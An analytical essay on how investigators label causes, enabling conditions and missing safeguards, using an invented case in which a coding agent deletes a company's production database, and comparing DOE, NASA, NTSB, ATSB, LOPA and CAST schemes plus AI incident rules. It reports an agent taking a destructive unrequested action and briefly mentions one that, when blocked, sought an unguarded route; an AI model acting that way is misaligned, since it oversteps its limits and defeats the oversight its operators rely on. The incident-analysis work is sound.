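In *Naive causality*, Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird (2001) argue that "cause" and "allow" mean different things. "A will cause B" rules out A happening without B, while "A will allow B" usually rules out B happening without A. They think people tell causes from enabling conditions by imagining which combinations of A and B are possible, and that neither factor has to be constant.

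Their main example is an explosion. A storage tank may or may not contain petrol vapour. If it does, a spark or a naked flame will ignite it, but without vapour there is no explosion. So the vapour allows the explosion and the spark causes it. In a second case, an electrical coil inside a canister gives off sparks from time to time. Adding petrol vapour or gunpowder will cause an explosion, but neither will explode without a spark. Here the spark allows the explosion and the vapour causes it.

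For Cheng and Novick, an enabling condition has to be constant within the comparison set. To test this, Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird gave 20 students descriptions in which neither factor was constant. In one, poor flowers grow well with a new fertiliser if they get good sunlight, but never without the sunlight. Another swaps the roles of sunlight and fertiliser. The students identified the cause and the enabling condition correctly in 85% of trials, which is a problem for Cheng and Novick's account. However, the word "given" introduces the enabling condition in all four versions of the flower example, so they could reply that the wording invites readers to hold it constant.

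People also draw different conclusions from *cause* and *allow*. When Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird told 129 applicants to an Italian university that eating protein *will cause* a woman to gain weight, and that she will eat protein, 93% concluded that she would gain weight. Only 30% did when the wording was *will allow*.

To apply the account to the database, the investigators have to decide what else could have happened, and reasonable assumptions lead to opposite answers. One assumption is that reviewers at a gate refuse every destructive command, but the agent might have destroyed the data some other way, such as by wiping the disk. The other is that the agent had no other way, but reviewers sometimes approve commands they should refuse.

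| Gate | Deletion command | First assumption | Second assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Issued | Lost | Lost |
| Missing | Not issued | Lost or kept | Kept |
| In place | Issued | Kept | Lost or kept |
| In place | Not issued | Kept | Kept |

On the first assumption, the company never loses the database while it has a gate, so the missing gate allowed the loss and the command caused it. The credential also allowed the loss, since the agent needed it both to run the command and to wipe the disk. On the second assumption, the company never loses the database without the command, so the command allowed the loss and the missing gate caused it. Most likely, the agent had another way to destroy the database and reviewers make mistakes. In that case, neither the command nor the missing gate is strictly necessary for the loss, so necessity no longer distinguishes the enabling condition from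 the cause.

When an agent behaves differently from run to run, an investigator who reports that a prompt "caused" its action should expect some readers to think the prompt would produce that action every time. Frosch and Johnson-Laird (2011), in *Is everyday causation deterministic or probabilistic?*, report four experiments in which most participants took a single counterexample to refute "A causes B". By that standard, the engineer's instruction did not cause the command, because the agent received the same instruction in 46 other reruns at the first site and deleted nothing.

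Frosch, Cowley and Johnson-Laird later applied the distinction to legal settings in *Causes, enablers, and the law*. In one of their stories, Mary throws a lighted cigarette into a bush, and just as it is going out, Laura deliberately throws petrol on it. The fire burns down a neighbour's house. Across three experiments with a total of 86 students, participants rated people in Laura's position as more of a cause and more responsible than people in Mary's. They also gave the people in Laura's position longer prison sentences and made them pay more in damages. The difference remained when each story mentioned only one of the two people. But Laura acted deliberately, while Mary seems only to have been careless, so the students may partly have been punishing intent, which would tell us little about a coding agent.

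Frosch and colleagues concede that an account based on forces might also explain their results. The psychologist Phillip Wolff developed one in *Representing Causation* (2007) and tested it with animations of fans blowing on a boat. Roughly, a cause overcomes a thing's own tendency, while an enabling condition helps a thing go where it was already tending. A database left alone stays as it is, so the command caused the loss, and the credential helped the command along. The missing gate exerted no force. One can treat an absence as the removal of a force that was holding something back, which fits a gate that somebody overrode but hardly fits one that nobody ever built.

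### Lewis's refusal to choose

David Lewis saw no objective difference between a trigger and an enabling condition. In his 1973 paper "Causation" he observed that people single out the abnormal causes, or those under human control, or those they think good or bad, or just those they want to talk about. On his view the command, the credential and the missing gate are equally causes of the loss, and a column that ranks one above the others reflects the investigators' reasons for singling it out.

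Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, describes a similar view as common among philosophers. On this view, historians who argue about "the" cause of the First World War are arguing about which cause mattered most.

Lewis is right that the facts about the database don't determine which runs the investigators should compare. But once they have chosen the 50 runs at the first site, anyone can check that the command varied with the loss and the missing gate did not. The label is therefore not just a matter of taste, although it depends on the question the investigators ask, which they can write down.

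Lipton points out that the distinction between causes and conditions depends on the contrast one has in mind, the background one takes as given, and how broadly one describes the effect. Whether the effect would have occurred without the factor does not seem to depend on these things. That is a good reason to record a factor's role, as trigger or enabling condition, in a separate column from whether it made a difference.

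### Can an agent's action break the chain?

Suppose the developer of the coding agent shipped it without requiring a person to confirm deletions. After the loss, the developer argues that the agent's decision came between this omission and the harm, just as a burglar's decision comes between an unlocked door and a theft.

The argument relies on Hart and Honoré's third requirement. In a case of theirs that Lipton discusses, A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. The flames are about to flicker out when B, acting independently, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that B's act caused the forest fire and A's did not. *Causing Things and Doing Things* (Steward 2014) quotes their explanation. Their basic case of responsibility is "He did it", where someone breaks or bends a thing directly. "He caused it" extends this to more distant harm,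 as long as the act needs only normal conditions to produce the harm. When the harm also needs another person's intervention, the case no longer resembles simply doing it.

If the agent's action counts as an intervening act, the missing confirmation step is only a condition of the failure. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, as Lipton reconstructs it, an intervening act must be voluntary and intended to exploit the situation that the earlier act created. The coding agent deleted the database because it misread an instruction. A human engineer who made the same mistake would not have been exploiting the missing confirmation step either, so the developer's argument fails here even if an AI system can act voluntarily.

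The case is harder when an agent is blocked, searches for an unguarded route and takes it. The PocketOS agent came closer to this, though a transcript is weak evidence of what an agent intended. Even then, the rule has an exception for opportunities that people commonly exploit. Someone who leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York is still a cause of its theft. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), the court held a decorator liable after he left a client's house unlocked and a thief walked in. A confirmation step exists to stop agents from doing damage, so a developer who left it out can hardly treat such damage as an outside intervention.

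Courts don't apply the rule evenly. Frosch and colleagues compare two rulings. In one, the court found that some gun manufacturers were a "proximate" cause of murders committed with their guns, because they had negligently oversupplied shops in states with weak gun laws. In the other, a contractor had left a lift shaft open, and a boy who knew the lift wasn't there invited someone to step in. The court held that the boy's free act broke the causal connection. After an AI failure, a developer could cite the second ruling to argue that someone else's free act broke the connection to its own conduct, and a customer could cite the first to argue that the developer was still a cause.

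If the agent's action counts only as a component's behaviour, like a valve sticking, no free choice separates the omission from the harm, so the missing confirmation step still counts as a cause. Hart and Honoré also let abnormal events break the causal connection. If A knocks B down and a falling tree then kills B, A did not cause the death. The developer cannot use this exception for the agent's command, because the intervening event must be independent of the earlier act, and an agent's behaviour is not independent of the developer who trained or configured it. The reruns have also already shown that the command was not abnormal.

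Foresight also matters. Hart and Honoré say that someone who leaves a small fire burning, knowing that a hurricane is on its way, does cause the destruction that follows. Lipton explains that we treat the foreseen hurricane as part of the background when we judge how likely the fire was to spread. The company had a similar warning when the test database was deleted in March, but the developer had it only if somebody passed the news on.

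The two readings therefore differ most when an agent does something that looks deliberate and that nobody had reason to expect. On the first reading, the developer's omission no longer counts as a cause, while on the second it usually does. Steward argues that human agents can themselves be causes, and not just the places where causal events happen. Defending the first reading would require showing that this is also true of a coding agent, and a log entry containing the command wouldn't be enough evidence. A practical argument for the second reading is that a coding agent can't pay damages, so if its actions broke the causal chain, there might be nobody left to answer for the loss. But that argument is about responsibility and belongs in a legal opinion.

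In the record, the investigators can treat the command as a component's behaviour and leave the legal question open. A gate would have stopped this deletion however a court rules, so the second column stays the same. Lipton makes a similar point about the lift shaft. We might not hold the contractor responsible, but leaving the shaft open could still be a cause of the injury, unless the boy would almost certainly have found another way to do the harm. For an agent, investigators can use the replays with a gate to determine whether it would have found another way.

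### Filling in the role

Analysts should write the criterion and the comparison set beside every label. For example, a reader can check the claim that "the command was the trigger, because in 50 runs of this task at the first site the company lost its database only when the agent issued the command." Without that explanation, readers may argue about the word "trigger."

The trigger is probably best identified as an event that varied with the failure across runs of the same task, because such an event explains why the failure happened on a particular run. The other factors stayed constant across those runs, so investigators have to vary each one in additional runs to test whether it contributed.

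| Factor | Role | Criterion | Comparison set |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Trigger | Event that varied with the loss | 50 runs at the first site |
| K | Enabling condition | Constant there; matters once it varies | The same runs, plus runs with a credential limited to the task |
| G absent | Missing safeguard | Constant there; matters once it varies | The same runs, plus 50 at the second site, which has a gate |
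| M absent | Missing safeguard | Constant there; matters only if R varies too | The same runs, plus runs with both an alert and a responder |
| R absent | Missing safeguard | Constant there; matters only if M varies too | The same runs, plus runs with both an alert and a responder |

Few companies have a second site that differs in the right way. Investigators can use replays or another company's records instead. If they have neither, they should still make the comparison and label it as imagined, because without it they will again overlook the safeguards that the company has always lacked.

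## What investigation standards call these factors

The investigator has now recorded a role for every factor, but often can't use "trigger" or "missing safeguard" in the final report because a regulator, a client or the company's manual prescribes the vocabulary. These vocabularies developed in different industries, and some give the same word opposite meanings.

### Root causes

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Causal Analysis* (2024) contains one of the fuller sets of definitions. The department oversees nuclear sites and research laboratories, and its standard has three main labels:

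- A *direct cause* is an immediate event or condition that caused the incident.
- A *contributing cause* is an event or condition that, together with other causes, made the incident more likely, but did not cause it individually.
- A *root cause* is a factor whose correction would prevent the same or similar incidents. It is "higher-order", meaning that it concerns a class of deficiencies and not a single fault.

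In the database case, the agent's command is the direct cause. Many engineers would call the missing gate the root cause, because a gate would stop the same thing from happening again. On a strict reading of the department's definition, however, the missing gate is a single fault, and the root cause would be whatever let the engineer's March warning go unread. The company could put a gate on delete commands and still have no habit of acting on such warnings. The next agent might then email customers' records to a stranger because outgoing mail has no gate either.

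The department also has a tree of codes so that it can count causes across sites. One code covers an organisation's failure to use earlier experience to prevent a recurrence, which fits the March warning. The missing alert fits a design code for errors that went unnoticed because the system could not be monitored. The missing responder fits a management code for too few staff. The alert and the responder are therefore on different branches, and someone reading the totals could not tell that neither would have helped without the other.

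The tree has no good place for the command itself. Its branches are design, equipment, human performance, management, communications, training and "other", and the standard describes an initiating action as something an individual does. An investigator therefore has to code the agent either as equipment or as a person who made an error. Either choice is defensible, but if a company lets each team choose, its statistics on AI failures will be too inconsistent to be useful.

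NASA's mishap procedure, NPR 8621.1, uses a longer chain of causes. A *proximate cause* is an event or condition that came immediately before the bad outcome and led directly to it. Removing it would have prevented the outcome. *Intermediate causes* lie behind the proximate cause, and *root causes*, which are organisational factors, lie behind those. In training slides, NASA warns against stopping after identifying the failed part or person and the immediate cause, because the underlying causes may go on producing similar mishaps.

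Under this scheme the command, the credential and the missing gate can all be proximate causes, because a proximate cause can be a condition as well as an event. The Air Force Safety Center's *Rosetta Stone for Space Mishaps* (2024), which compares the terms of several US agencies, says an event in NPR 8621.1 is one discrete action, such as a pipe breaking. The Department of Energy also counts conditions and hidden organisational weaknesses as events, so the missing gate would be an event there but not under NPR 8621.1.

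(Anyone who cites the NASA procedure should give the version. A list of directives from NASA gives version D an expiry date of July 2025, and NASA's *Mishap Program Highlights 2024 Milestones and Improvements* (2025) described a new version E as close to release.)

*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, defines a root cause as a defect in a software or human system that, if repaired, gives confidence that the event won't happen again in the same way. An incident can have several root causes. This definition is easier to meet than the Department of Energy's because a single fault can qualify, so the missing gate counts as a root cause under it. The command goes in the separate trigger field.

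All three organisations use "root cause" for what people ordinarily call a condition. A customer who reads "Root cause: no approval gate" may conclude that the company is hiding what its agent did. Investigators can avoid most of this misunderstanding by including the trigger in the same sentence, as in "The agent issued a deletion command, and there was no approval gate to hold it."

A root-cause finding also needs different evidence from a but-for finding. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a textbook chapter on incident analysis, recommends using counterfactual reasoning to distinguish causal factors from context, and then other methods to identify the root causes that threaten future safety. If the company revoked the agent's credential at 15:00 and has since made it impossible to issue another like it, the credential is still a causal factor in the loss, but it no longer threatens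 future safety.

### Probable causes and contributing factors

US law requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to establish the "cause or probable cause" of the accidents it investigates, but doesn't define either term. The Board's members vote on a short statement of the probable cause, often followed by a list of contributing factors. The Board has no written test for separating the two, so the statement mostly reflects what its members think matters most. It doesn't have to name the trigger. For example, after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, the Board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, although she was there as a safeguard.

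Congress barred the use of the Board's reports in lawsuits for damages. This protects the investigation, but newspapers can still treat "probable cause" as a verdict.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the rules for air accident investigation in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which defines causes as actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident. The definition includes omissions, although philosophers have argued for decades about whether an omission can be a cause. ICAO now also defines a *contributing factor* as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. An investigator may list causes, contributing factors or both, and neither label implies fault.

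Australia's transport investigators went further and stopped using "cause". Michael Walker and Kym Bills explained why in a 2008 report for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. The ATSB has two objections to the word: lawyers associate it strongly with blame and liability, and philosophers disagree about what it means. It therefore used "contributing safety factor", since shortened to "contributing factor". In the ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*, this is an event or condition that increases risk and without which one of three things would probably be true:

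1. The accident would not have happened.
2. Its consequences would not have happened or would have been less serious.
3. Another contributing factor would not have happened or existed.

"Probably" means a likelihood of about two in three, which is stricter than the civil courts' "more likely than not".

The third option lets investigators work backwards one link at a time. For example, they might trace a ship's grounding back through three links to a shift roster. If each link is 70% likely, each passes the test, and the roster counts as a contributing factor. But if the doubts about the links are independent, and the roster could have mattered only through them, the chance that a better roster would have prevented the grounding is 0.7³, or about 34%. The ATSB openly accepts this because it wants to find remote organisational factors that a direct comparison with the accident would screen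 out, and it isn't apportioning liability. This tradeoff suits a safety agency, but a company that borrows the method should publish the links in its report. Otherwise, whoever wrote the roster will assume the investigators thought it probably caused the grounding.

The bureau's own history shows that a definition can change what investigators find. Until 1983 its predecessor reported a single cause for each accident, and a tribunal criticised it for naming only a pilot's action in one case. It then switched to reporting "significant factors", defined as those without which the accident would not have occurred. Investigators mostly read this as requiring near certainty. According to the ATSB, they rarely listed organisational factors because they could be that sure only about technical faults and pilots' actions. Investigators reading a coding agent's transcript could make the same error,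 because the transcript records the command the agent ran, while they have to infer what the missing gate would have done.

After the bureau investigated a fatal 2005 crash near Lockhart River, Australia's aviation regulator objected to the new definition, arguing that two in three was too low a threshold. The coroner in that case mostly praised the bureau but doubted that anyone can gauge judgements about human behaviour with such precision. He also thought that more serious findings should require more evidence. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported that two independent assessments, one of them the coroner's, found most of the criticism unwarranted. The coroner's point about precision still seems right, and the bureau now describes its percentages as only an indication of meaning.

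The ATSB also does not rank contributing factors, because ranking takes more decisions and people read it as a ranking of blame. Instead it ranks *safety issues*, meaning weaknesses in an organisation or system, by the risk they pose in future. When a Boeing 747 overran a runway at Bangkok in 1999, heavy rain was a contributing factor but not a safety issue, while the bureau treated the ungrooved runway as a safety issue even though it judged that the lack of grooves did not contribute. A safety issue that did not contribute to an accident can be more urgent than any factor that did.

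Cybersecurity specialists have started to borrow the vocabulary. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, a study of what they could learn from aviation, recommends "contributing factors" in place of root-cause analysis, because several factors usually combine and correcting any one of them might have been enough. Before adopting the term, though, a company has to decide which meaning it wants:

- At the ATSB, a contributing factor is something without which the accident *probably would not* have happened.
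- Under Annex 13, it is something without which the accident would have been less likely or less severe.
- At NASA, it is something that may have contributed but whose removal *would not by itself* have prevented the accident.

Under NASA's definitions, the missing alert, which nobody would have read, is a contributing factor, but under the ATSB's it is not one when taken alone. The missing gate is a contributing factor for the ATSB if someone would probably have refused the command, whereas NASA classes it as a cause. A reader who moves between the two agencies' reports without checking the definitions will misread the role of both missing safeguards.

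### Latent conditions and protection layers

The psychologist James Reason divided the factors by where they arise and how long they last. *Active failures* are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and they take effect almost at once. *Latent conditions* come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and the people who write procedures, and can lie dormant for years. Some, such as understaffing, provoke errors, and others weaken the system's defences.

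The gate, the alert and the responder are holes of this kind, and the broad credential is also a latent condition. The command is an active failure only if we treat the agent as one of the people operating the system. If we treat it as equipment, the nearest human act is the engineer's instruction to free disk space, so the active failure becomes hers, even though the same request was harmless in 46 of 50 reruns. That would be a bad result. I doubt Reason's scheme requires it, but an investigator filling in a form could easily reach it.

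The same risk exists in the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for US naval aviation from Reason's work. It has four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. The levels are a useful prompt, since a team that has found nothing above the first level probably hasn't looked for it. In its coding guidance, the US Navy's Naval Safety Command sets no minimum or maximum number of codes and rightly tells investigators not to force a code to fit. It also advises them to be willing to drop contentious codes. After an AI failure, the contentious codes will often be the ones about missing safeguards, so a team should at least record which codes it dropped and who objected.

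Chemical engineers treat missing safeguards in yet another way. They use *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA), mostly before any accident, to judge whether a plant has enough protection against a given scenario. The scenario begins with an *initiating event*, such as a valve sticking open. An *enabling condition* is an operating state that does not start the scenario but must be present for it to cause harm, such as a reactor being in start-up mode. An *independent protection layer* is a device, system or action that can stop the scenario regardless of what started it or what the other layers do.

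In LOPA, the broad credential is an enabling condition and the missing gate is an absent protection layer. The two enter the calculation in different places, and the analyst gives no credit for the absent layer. Someone from another field might well call a missing interlock an enabling condition, since it allowed the accident. If they then read a LOPA study that lists only one enabling condition, they may think only one thing was wrong, when the plant could have had no protection at all.

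Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) handles the alert and the responder better than most schemes do. It counts an alarm and the person who answers it as a single layer, because neither stops anything alone. An analyst would therefore give the company no partial credit for only switching on the alert.

### The database case under each scheme

The table applies the definitions to the five factors. It assumes that a person at the gate would probably have refused the command.

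| Scheme | T: the command | K: the credential | G absent: no gate | M and R absent: no alert, no responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Direct cause | Contributing cause | Contributing cause, with the root cause behind it | Contributing causes |
| NASA | Proximate cause | Proximate cause (a condition) | Proximate cause (a condition) | Contributing factors |
| NTSB | Probable cause, most likely | Contributing factor | Contributing factor, or part of the probable cause | Contributing factors |
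| ICAO Annex 13 | Cause | Cause or contributing factor | Cause or contributing factor | Contributing factor, as a pair |
| ATSB | Contributing factor | Contributing factor | Contributing factor | Contributing factor as a pair, if they would probably have saved the database |
| Reason and HFACS | Active failure | Latent condition | Latent condition | Latent conditions |
| LOPA | Initiating event | Enabling condition | Absent protection layer | One absent protection layer |
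| Google | Trigger | Root cause | Root cause | Root cause, as a pair |

Some of these cells are judgement calls. For example, the Department of Energy allows a condition to be a direct cause, so another analyst could classify the credential as one. The column for the command is the most uniform because nearly every scheme has a term for the last event. The schemes differ most on the missing gate.

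### Leveson's case against root causes

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the search for root causes is a mistake. Her method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), treats safety as a control problem. People and machines at each level of an organisation are supposed to keep the level below them within safe limits, and they need feedback to do it. After an accident, investigators ask why these controls were inadequate.

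The method has five parts. The investigators first define the system and the hazard and list the events, without assigning blame. They then draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to them. Next, they ask what each controller was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed right at the time. They then look for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication between teams or a gradual loosening of practice. Finally, they recommend changes and say how the company will check that the changes work.

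In the database case, the structure runs from the company's managers to the platform team, then to the engineer and the agent, and then to the database. The agent took "free disk space" to include deleting anything large. The engineer may have believed the agent could reach only test systems. The platform team assumed the hosting company sent its own alerts. The managers believed agents had caused no trouble, because the notes about the test database never reached them. All of these beliefs were wrong, and they persisted because no feedback corrected them.

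This is more informative than "no approval gate" because it explains how a reasonably competent company came to have no gate, no alert and nobody on call at the same time, which would otherwise look like a coincidence. CAST also works well for accidents in which nothing broke. The credential was valid, the platform executed a valid command, and the agent produced the sort of output that language models sometimes produce, so an investigator looking for a failed component might not find one.

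Leveson makes two main arguments against root causes. The first is that identifying a root cause gives people an illusion of control. They fix that cause and feel safer, but leave in place the system that produced it, which then produces a slightly different problem. The second is that the choice of root cause is arbitrary, since investigators tend to stop at whatever is familiar or convenient, or at a person they can blame. Rasmussen makes a similar point about stop-rules, but Leveson draws a stronger conclusion, that investigators should neither look harder for the right root cause nor rank the causes they find.

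The obvious objection to weighting all findings equally is that someone has to decide which to act on first. A company can't rebuild its whole control structure at once, and a regulator who receives thirty equally weighted findings has to choose which ones to enforce. If investigators don't set priorities, a manager who knows less about the case will, and may well pick the findings that are cheapest to fix. A long list of findings is also easy to ignore.

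I think both sides can have most of what they want. Leveson objects to ranking causes, while the manager and the regulator need a ranking of repairs. The ATSB already separates the two when it declines to rank contributing factors but grades safety issues by future risk. An investigator can use CAST to find out why the gate was missing, leave the causes unranked, and still tell the company to build the gate before it addresses the rota. But the investigator gives up explaining to the public in a single sentence why the accident happened, which might be a real loss when the cause is simple.

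### What AI rules ask for

Lawmakers have mostly avoided these disputes by using broad causal language. The EU AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident uses the same phrase and a similar list, but with lower thresholds. The OECD definition is not law and mainly guides people who collect incidents.

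"Indirectly" covers cases where a person acts between the AI system and the harm. In draft guidance from 2025, the European Commission gave the example of a doctor who harms a patient by relying on an AI system's misreading of a medical image. A court might find that the doctor's decision breaks the chain of responsibility, but the incident still meets the definition. That doesn't depend on which factor was the main cause, so a company can report an incident without having decided this.

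Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident once they have established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. They must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Few providers have to do this yet, because in 2026 the EU postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A coding agent for routine work probably isn't a high-risk system anyway.

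The Act's duties for the largest general-purpose models do apply in December 2026. Their providers must track and report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The final *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which providers can voluntarily use to show compliance, adds detail. A signatory sends a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. It must then send the authorities a final report, including a root-cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

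The Code requires an unusual kind of root-cause analysis, in which the provider describes the model outputs that directly or indirectly led to the incident and the factors that contributed to generating them, including the inputs and any failures or circumventions of its safety measures. For the database case, this would mean a careful description of the command and the prompt behind it. But the provider could follow the wording closely and never mention the missing gate, which didn't contribute to generating the command and couldn't fail or be circumvented because nobody had built it.

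The Code also asks for the chain of events, and the word "including" leaves room for more, so a provider can also report safeguards that were missing. It should, because a regulator who sees only failures and circumventions will learn most about the companies that had safeguards. The practical difficulty is that the gate, the alert and the rota belonged to the provider's customer, and the provider may know nothing about them.

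California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires reports of a narrower set of incidents. A *critical safety incident* includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. Developers have 15 days to report one to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger to life. The report must state the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it doesn't have to state a cause. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the California law closely but shortens the deadline to 72 hours.

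The OECD would count the loss of one company's database as an AI incident. The EU's duty for general-purpose models would cover it only if the harm to property was serious, and neither state law would cover it unless it was part of something far worse. So for most failures of this size, no AI rule determines which terms the company uses.

### Choosing a scheme, and moving between two

If a regulator or contract prescribes a scheme, the company should use it in that report and keep its own record unchanged. Otherwise the choice depends mainly on what the company wants to do with the result. LOPA suits a team that has designed its safeguards as separate layers and has some idea how reliable each one is. A company that wants to compare hundreds of incidents needs codes or fixed fields, like those of the Department of Energy or Google. If every component worked and the problem arose from how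 teams worked together, an investigation using CAST will find more than one using any list of labels, and the team can add labels afterwards.

The ATSB's terms are best suited to a single incident report on an AI agent. They have a stated threshold, explicitly cover absences, apply whether the agent is a person or a machine, and distinguish whether a factor mattered in the incident from whether it is still dangerous. Their main gap is the lack of a word for the trigger, but the record already has a column for that.

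Labels such as "contributing factor" rarely translate directly from one scheme to another. A translator should go back to the first team's findings about the factor and apply the second scheme's definition to them. If a NASA-style report lists "no deletion alert" as a contributing factor, the label means that an alert alone would not have prevented the loss. The missing alert therefore fails the ATSB's test when considered alone, and a reader who uses the ATSB's scheme should check whether something else, such as an empty rota, was masking its effect. To translate from the ATSB's scheme to LOPA, the reader needs to know whether each contributing factor was an event, an operating state or an absent safeguard. This information is in the role column, not the ATSB label.

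Some findings don't include enough information to translate into another scheme's labels. For example, "root cause: inadequate oversight" is too vague on its own. In such cases, it's better to leave the new label blank than to guess. Investigators should name the scheme they use, and its version, beside the label.

The company in the invented case chooses the ATSB's terms. Its reviewers nearly always refuse commands like this one, according to the approval logs, so the missing gate meets the two-in-three threshold. The alert and the responder together had about a 50% chance of saving the database by the earlier estimate, which is below the threshold. They fall under the ATSB's category "other factor that increased risk", which includes factors that may have contributed but for which the evidence is too weak.

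| Factor | Label (ATSB) |
|---|---|
| T | Contributing factor |
| K | Contributing factor; safety issue |
| G absent | Contributing factor; safety issue |
| M absent | Other factor that increased risk (with R absent); safety issue |
| R absent | Other factor that increased risk (with M absent); safety issue |

Under a "more likely than not" standard, which requires a probability above 50%, the same pair would be a borderline case. The safety issue beside the lower label still needs fixing, even though the monitoring team might read that label as clearing the team of fault.

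## Weighing triggers and safeguards with numbers

The last column to fill in the record is the weight of each factor. The ATSB's labels don't provide it, because the command, the credential and the missing gate all fall in the same category. To decide what to repair first, the company needs to know how many losses each repair would prevent. Reliability engineers have calculated this for industrial plants for decades, and much of their method applies to the database case.

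### Initiating and enabling events

Engineers often start with a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an unwanted outcome back to the combinations of faults that could cause it, linked by AND and OR. Lambert (2003), in *Use of Fault Tree Analysis for Automotive Reliability and Safety Analysis*, draws one for a car that won't start. The battery runs down if the driver leaves the headlights on AND either the warning alarm is inactive OR the driver doesn't respond to it. The alarm and the driver are related in the same way as the missing alert and the missing responder.

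A plain fault tree treats every fault in a combination alike, as Mackie's formula does. Dunglinson and Lambert (1983), in *Interval Reliability for Initiating and Enabling Events*, divided faults into two kinds. An *initiating event* disturbs the system, and an *enabling event* permits an initiating event to cause a failure. They applied the distinction first to a simplified pressure tank and then to a real chlorine vaporiser. Engineers still use it, and Kenexis' *Arbor Users Manual* (2025), the manual for a fault-tree program, has separate calculations for the two kinds of event.

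An enabling event is usually a state, despite its name. *Fault / Success Tree Analysis*, a chapter of the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, therefore recommends the words "event" and "state". An event happens at an instant and has a frequency, such as twice a year. A state lasts, and has a probability of existing at any given moment. In the manual's example, a man bangs his nose because he walks through a doorway (an event) while the door is closed (a state).

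In the database case, the command is the initiating event. The credential and a gate that is missing or out of order are both enabling events, although only the credential would count as an enabling condition in layer of protection analysis.

The manual allows only one event in any AND combination because multiplying two yearly frequencies gives a meaningless number "per year squared". If the agent issues 0.5 commands a year and holds the credential 40% of the time, multiplying the two gives 0.2 losses a year. The trigger therefore has a special place in the calculation regardless of who is asking, which is more than Mill would have allowed, but this doesn't make it more important.

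### Deletions per year

Suppose the company asks its agent to free disk space about six times a year. The agent issued the deletion command in 4 of 50 reruns, or 8%, so the company should expect about 0.5 unwanted destructive commands a year. The agent held the production credential in every rerun, but the company withdraws it between projects, so the agent holds it only 40% of the year. If we ignore the alert and the responder, the company can expect 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 deletions a year, or one every five years.

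To get the 0.5, the investigators needed to know how often the agent runs as well as how often it misbehaves. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, write that records of AI incidents rarely include how much the system was used. They analysed 479 cases of self-driving test cars in California dropping out of autonomous mode, and found that the companies ranked differently by number of events than by events per mile.

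Now add a gate. Gates break too, and this one sometimes stops working without anyone noticing, perhaps because an update changes the format of the agent's commands. Suppose this happens 0.2 times a year on average. The company tests the gate once a year with a harmless command and repairs it if necessary. Just after a test, the chance that the gate is out of order is close to zero, and it rises to about 0.2 just before the next test. The average is the gate's *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it doesn't work when a command arrives:

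probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval / 2 = 0.2 × 1 / 2 = 0.1

The company can then expect 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 deletions a year, or one every fifty years.

The division by two accounts for the order of events. The chance that a gate failure and a dangerous command happen in the same year is roughly 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In half of those cases, the gate breaks after someone has already refused the command, so the failure does no harm.

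| What the company does | Calculation | Expected deletions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Adds a gate and tests it yearly | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Adds a gate and tests it monthly | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.0083 | 0.0017 |
| Lets the agent hold the credential only 4% of the time, with no gate | 0.5 × 0.04 | 0.02 |

The credential is an enabling condition and the gate is a missing safeguard. Tightening the credential achieves exactly as much as adding the gate with yearly tests, but adding the gate with monthly tests achieves much more. So a factor's weight doesn't follow from whether it is labeled an enabling condition or a missing safeguard.

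A better model or a clearer instruction would also bring the figure down to 0.02 if it cut the dangerous commands tenfold, but that reduction would be harder to verify than a credential's expiry date, which the investigators can check in a minute. To be 95% confident that the agent now issues the command in fewer than 0.8% of runs, they would need about 375 reruns with no deletion command.

The figure of 0.0017 is also too low, because it covers only failures of the gate and leaves out mistakes by the person who reviews the requests. If reviewers wrongly approve 5% of commands like this one, their mistakes add about 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 deletions a year, and testing the software more often would not reduce that number.

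### When commands come often

The approximation is accurate only when the test interval is much shorter than the average time before the gate breaks. If the company tested the gate every ten years, the formula would give a probability of 1 that the gate is not working, while the exact average is about 0.57.

The formula also works only when demands are rare. Suppose the company runs a large fleet of agents that issues 500 unwanted destructive commands a year, 200 of them while holding the credential. The formula predicts 200 × 0.1 = 20 lost databases a year. But the gate breaks only once in five years, and the first command that gets through makes the failure obvious. If the company then repairs the gate, it loses about 0.2 databases a year. When demands are this frequent, analysts should use the rate at which the gate breaks rather than its probability of failure on demand.

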